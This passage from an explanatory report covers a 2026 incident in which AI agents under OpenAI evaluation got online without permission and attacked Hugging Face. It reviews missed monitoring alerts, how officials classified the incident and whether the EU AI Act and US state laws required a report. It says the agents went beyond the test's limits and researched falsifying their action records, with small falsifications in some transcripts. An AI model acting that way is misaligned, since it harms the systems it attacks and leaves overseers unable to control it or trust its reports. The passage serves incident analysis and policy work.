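People had also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After a further incident in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got online again. Stopping the test at that point would probably have been the easiest way to prevent the attack.

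Different people are responsible for these failures, including the researchers who train the models, the engineers who secure the test environment, Hugging Face's security staff and the managers who decide when a test must stop. An entry under "misalignment" would direct attention to the researchers, and an entry under "cyber security" to the engineers and security staff. A record of the whole pathway, like those that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, would include all four groups.

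### What officials called it

Officials tended to describe the attack, and similar ones that summer, in terms of their own responsibilities. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), focused on how the AI behaved, speaking of models "carrying out unsanctioned actions" and sometimes being deceptive. This is close to the Australian category of unauthorised behaviour. Britain's data protection regulator, which deals with the consequences of stolen data, focused on the harm and called the events "hacking incidents", according to ITPro's *Reports*. Neither statement names Hugging Face.

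The European Union came closest to an official classification. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it on the AI Act, about "incidents of loss of control of models". The Commission did not list the incidents, but the attack on Hugging Face was the most prominent of the year and very likely among them. Wijk, the first author of the outside investigation, is a member of the panel. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already described human loss of control over AI as one of the most serious security risks in August.

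The Commission has used similar language for less damaging events. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that there had been several recent cases of AI systems getting out of control. He was answering questions about a German website for software developers, which thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had turned into a message board between May and July. The website incident would hardly count as loss of control under the Safety Report's definition either.

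OpenAI changed its emphasis as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack and called the event a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August, it was also describing the agents' actions as misaligned and the event as a "warning shot".

None of these statements changed a risk category or a register. According to ITPro, the British government was still only considering a reporting rule in October, in connection with a cyber security bill before the House of Lords. Australia's planned mandatory rules followed a different break-in, at its Medicare portal.

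### Whether OpenAI had to report it

How an incident is classified can determine whether a company must report it to the authorities. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI informed them before it told the public. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July, so it must have informed the Commission within about a day of making the connection.

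It is less certain that the law required this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers say that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol complicates OpenAI's case because it was already on the market. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the argument for an exemption would presumably be stronger, even if the damage were the same.

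According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act also doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems".

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies, a step that comes before any formal proceedings, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient. Constantin repeats this but notes that her publication had not verified it. The requests show that the Commission considers tests worth investigating, but they don't settle whether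 the Act covers them.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" with four categories. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face does not qualify under them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

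When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues have since found that agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. These findings make it much easier to argue that there was deception, but a lawyer for OpenAI could still dispute that the risk of catastrophe was higher, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

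They propose requiring companies to report loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. A company could then report an incident like this one before anyone had determined whether it was deception, an accident or an attack. Under the existing state laws, even a mandatory report would need little more than the date and a short summary.
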